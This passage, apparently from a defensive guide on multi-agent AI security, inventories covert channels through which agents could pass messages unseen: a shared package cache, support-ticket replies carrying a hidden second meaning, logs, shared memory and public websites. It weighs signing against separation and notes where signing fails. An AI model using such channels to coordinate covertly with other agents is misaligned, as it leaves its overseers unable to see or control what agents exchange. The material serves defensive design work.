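The remedy depends on whether the agents need to communicate through that channel. The planner has to give the coder tasks, so the team should sign the tasks and have software reject unsigned ones before a model reads them. Nobody needs to send messages through the package cache, so the team can close that channel by removing the agents' shared access to it. Signing the cache entries would show the company which agent wrote each one but wouldn't stop the messages, because both agents could sign and every check would pass.

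With separate caches, the agents download the same packages several times, and with separate folders they have to exchange finished work through the repository. But separation leaves the team with fewer places to manage keys and checks, so it makes sense to separate the agents first and then sign whatever they still share.

Tickets need a different arrangement because the shop can't expect customers to sign their complaints, and the agents may still have to reply. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system designed on the assumption that agents will use unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. An agent gets read-only GitHub tools and proposes changes, and a separate job with limited permissions applies them after checks. The shop could handle ticket replies the same way, though the checks might miss a second meaning in an ordinary-looking reply.

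*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of privacy leaks, covers seven channels that the team can compare with its inventory: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and the files or other artifacts that agents produce. The shop's table leaves out logs, which belong there if one agent can read another's. It also leaves out final outputs, which a person might copy from one agent to another.

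No inventory of unauthorized channels will be complete if the agents have open internet access, because they could communicate on any site where they can post, as agents did openly on Moltbook. Restricting them to approved sites makes the task manageable, but the team still has to check each site for places where agents can leave text.

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend recording who wrote each entry in the stores that agents still share, and watching for agents that read entries written by others. Some of the reads this flags will be accidental. In one of their trials, two agents working on unrelated problems both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. When the first agent looked up its answer of 52, it found 77, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52.
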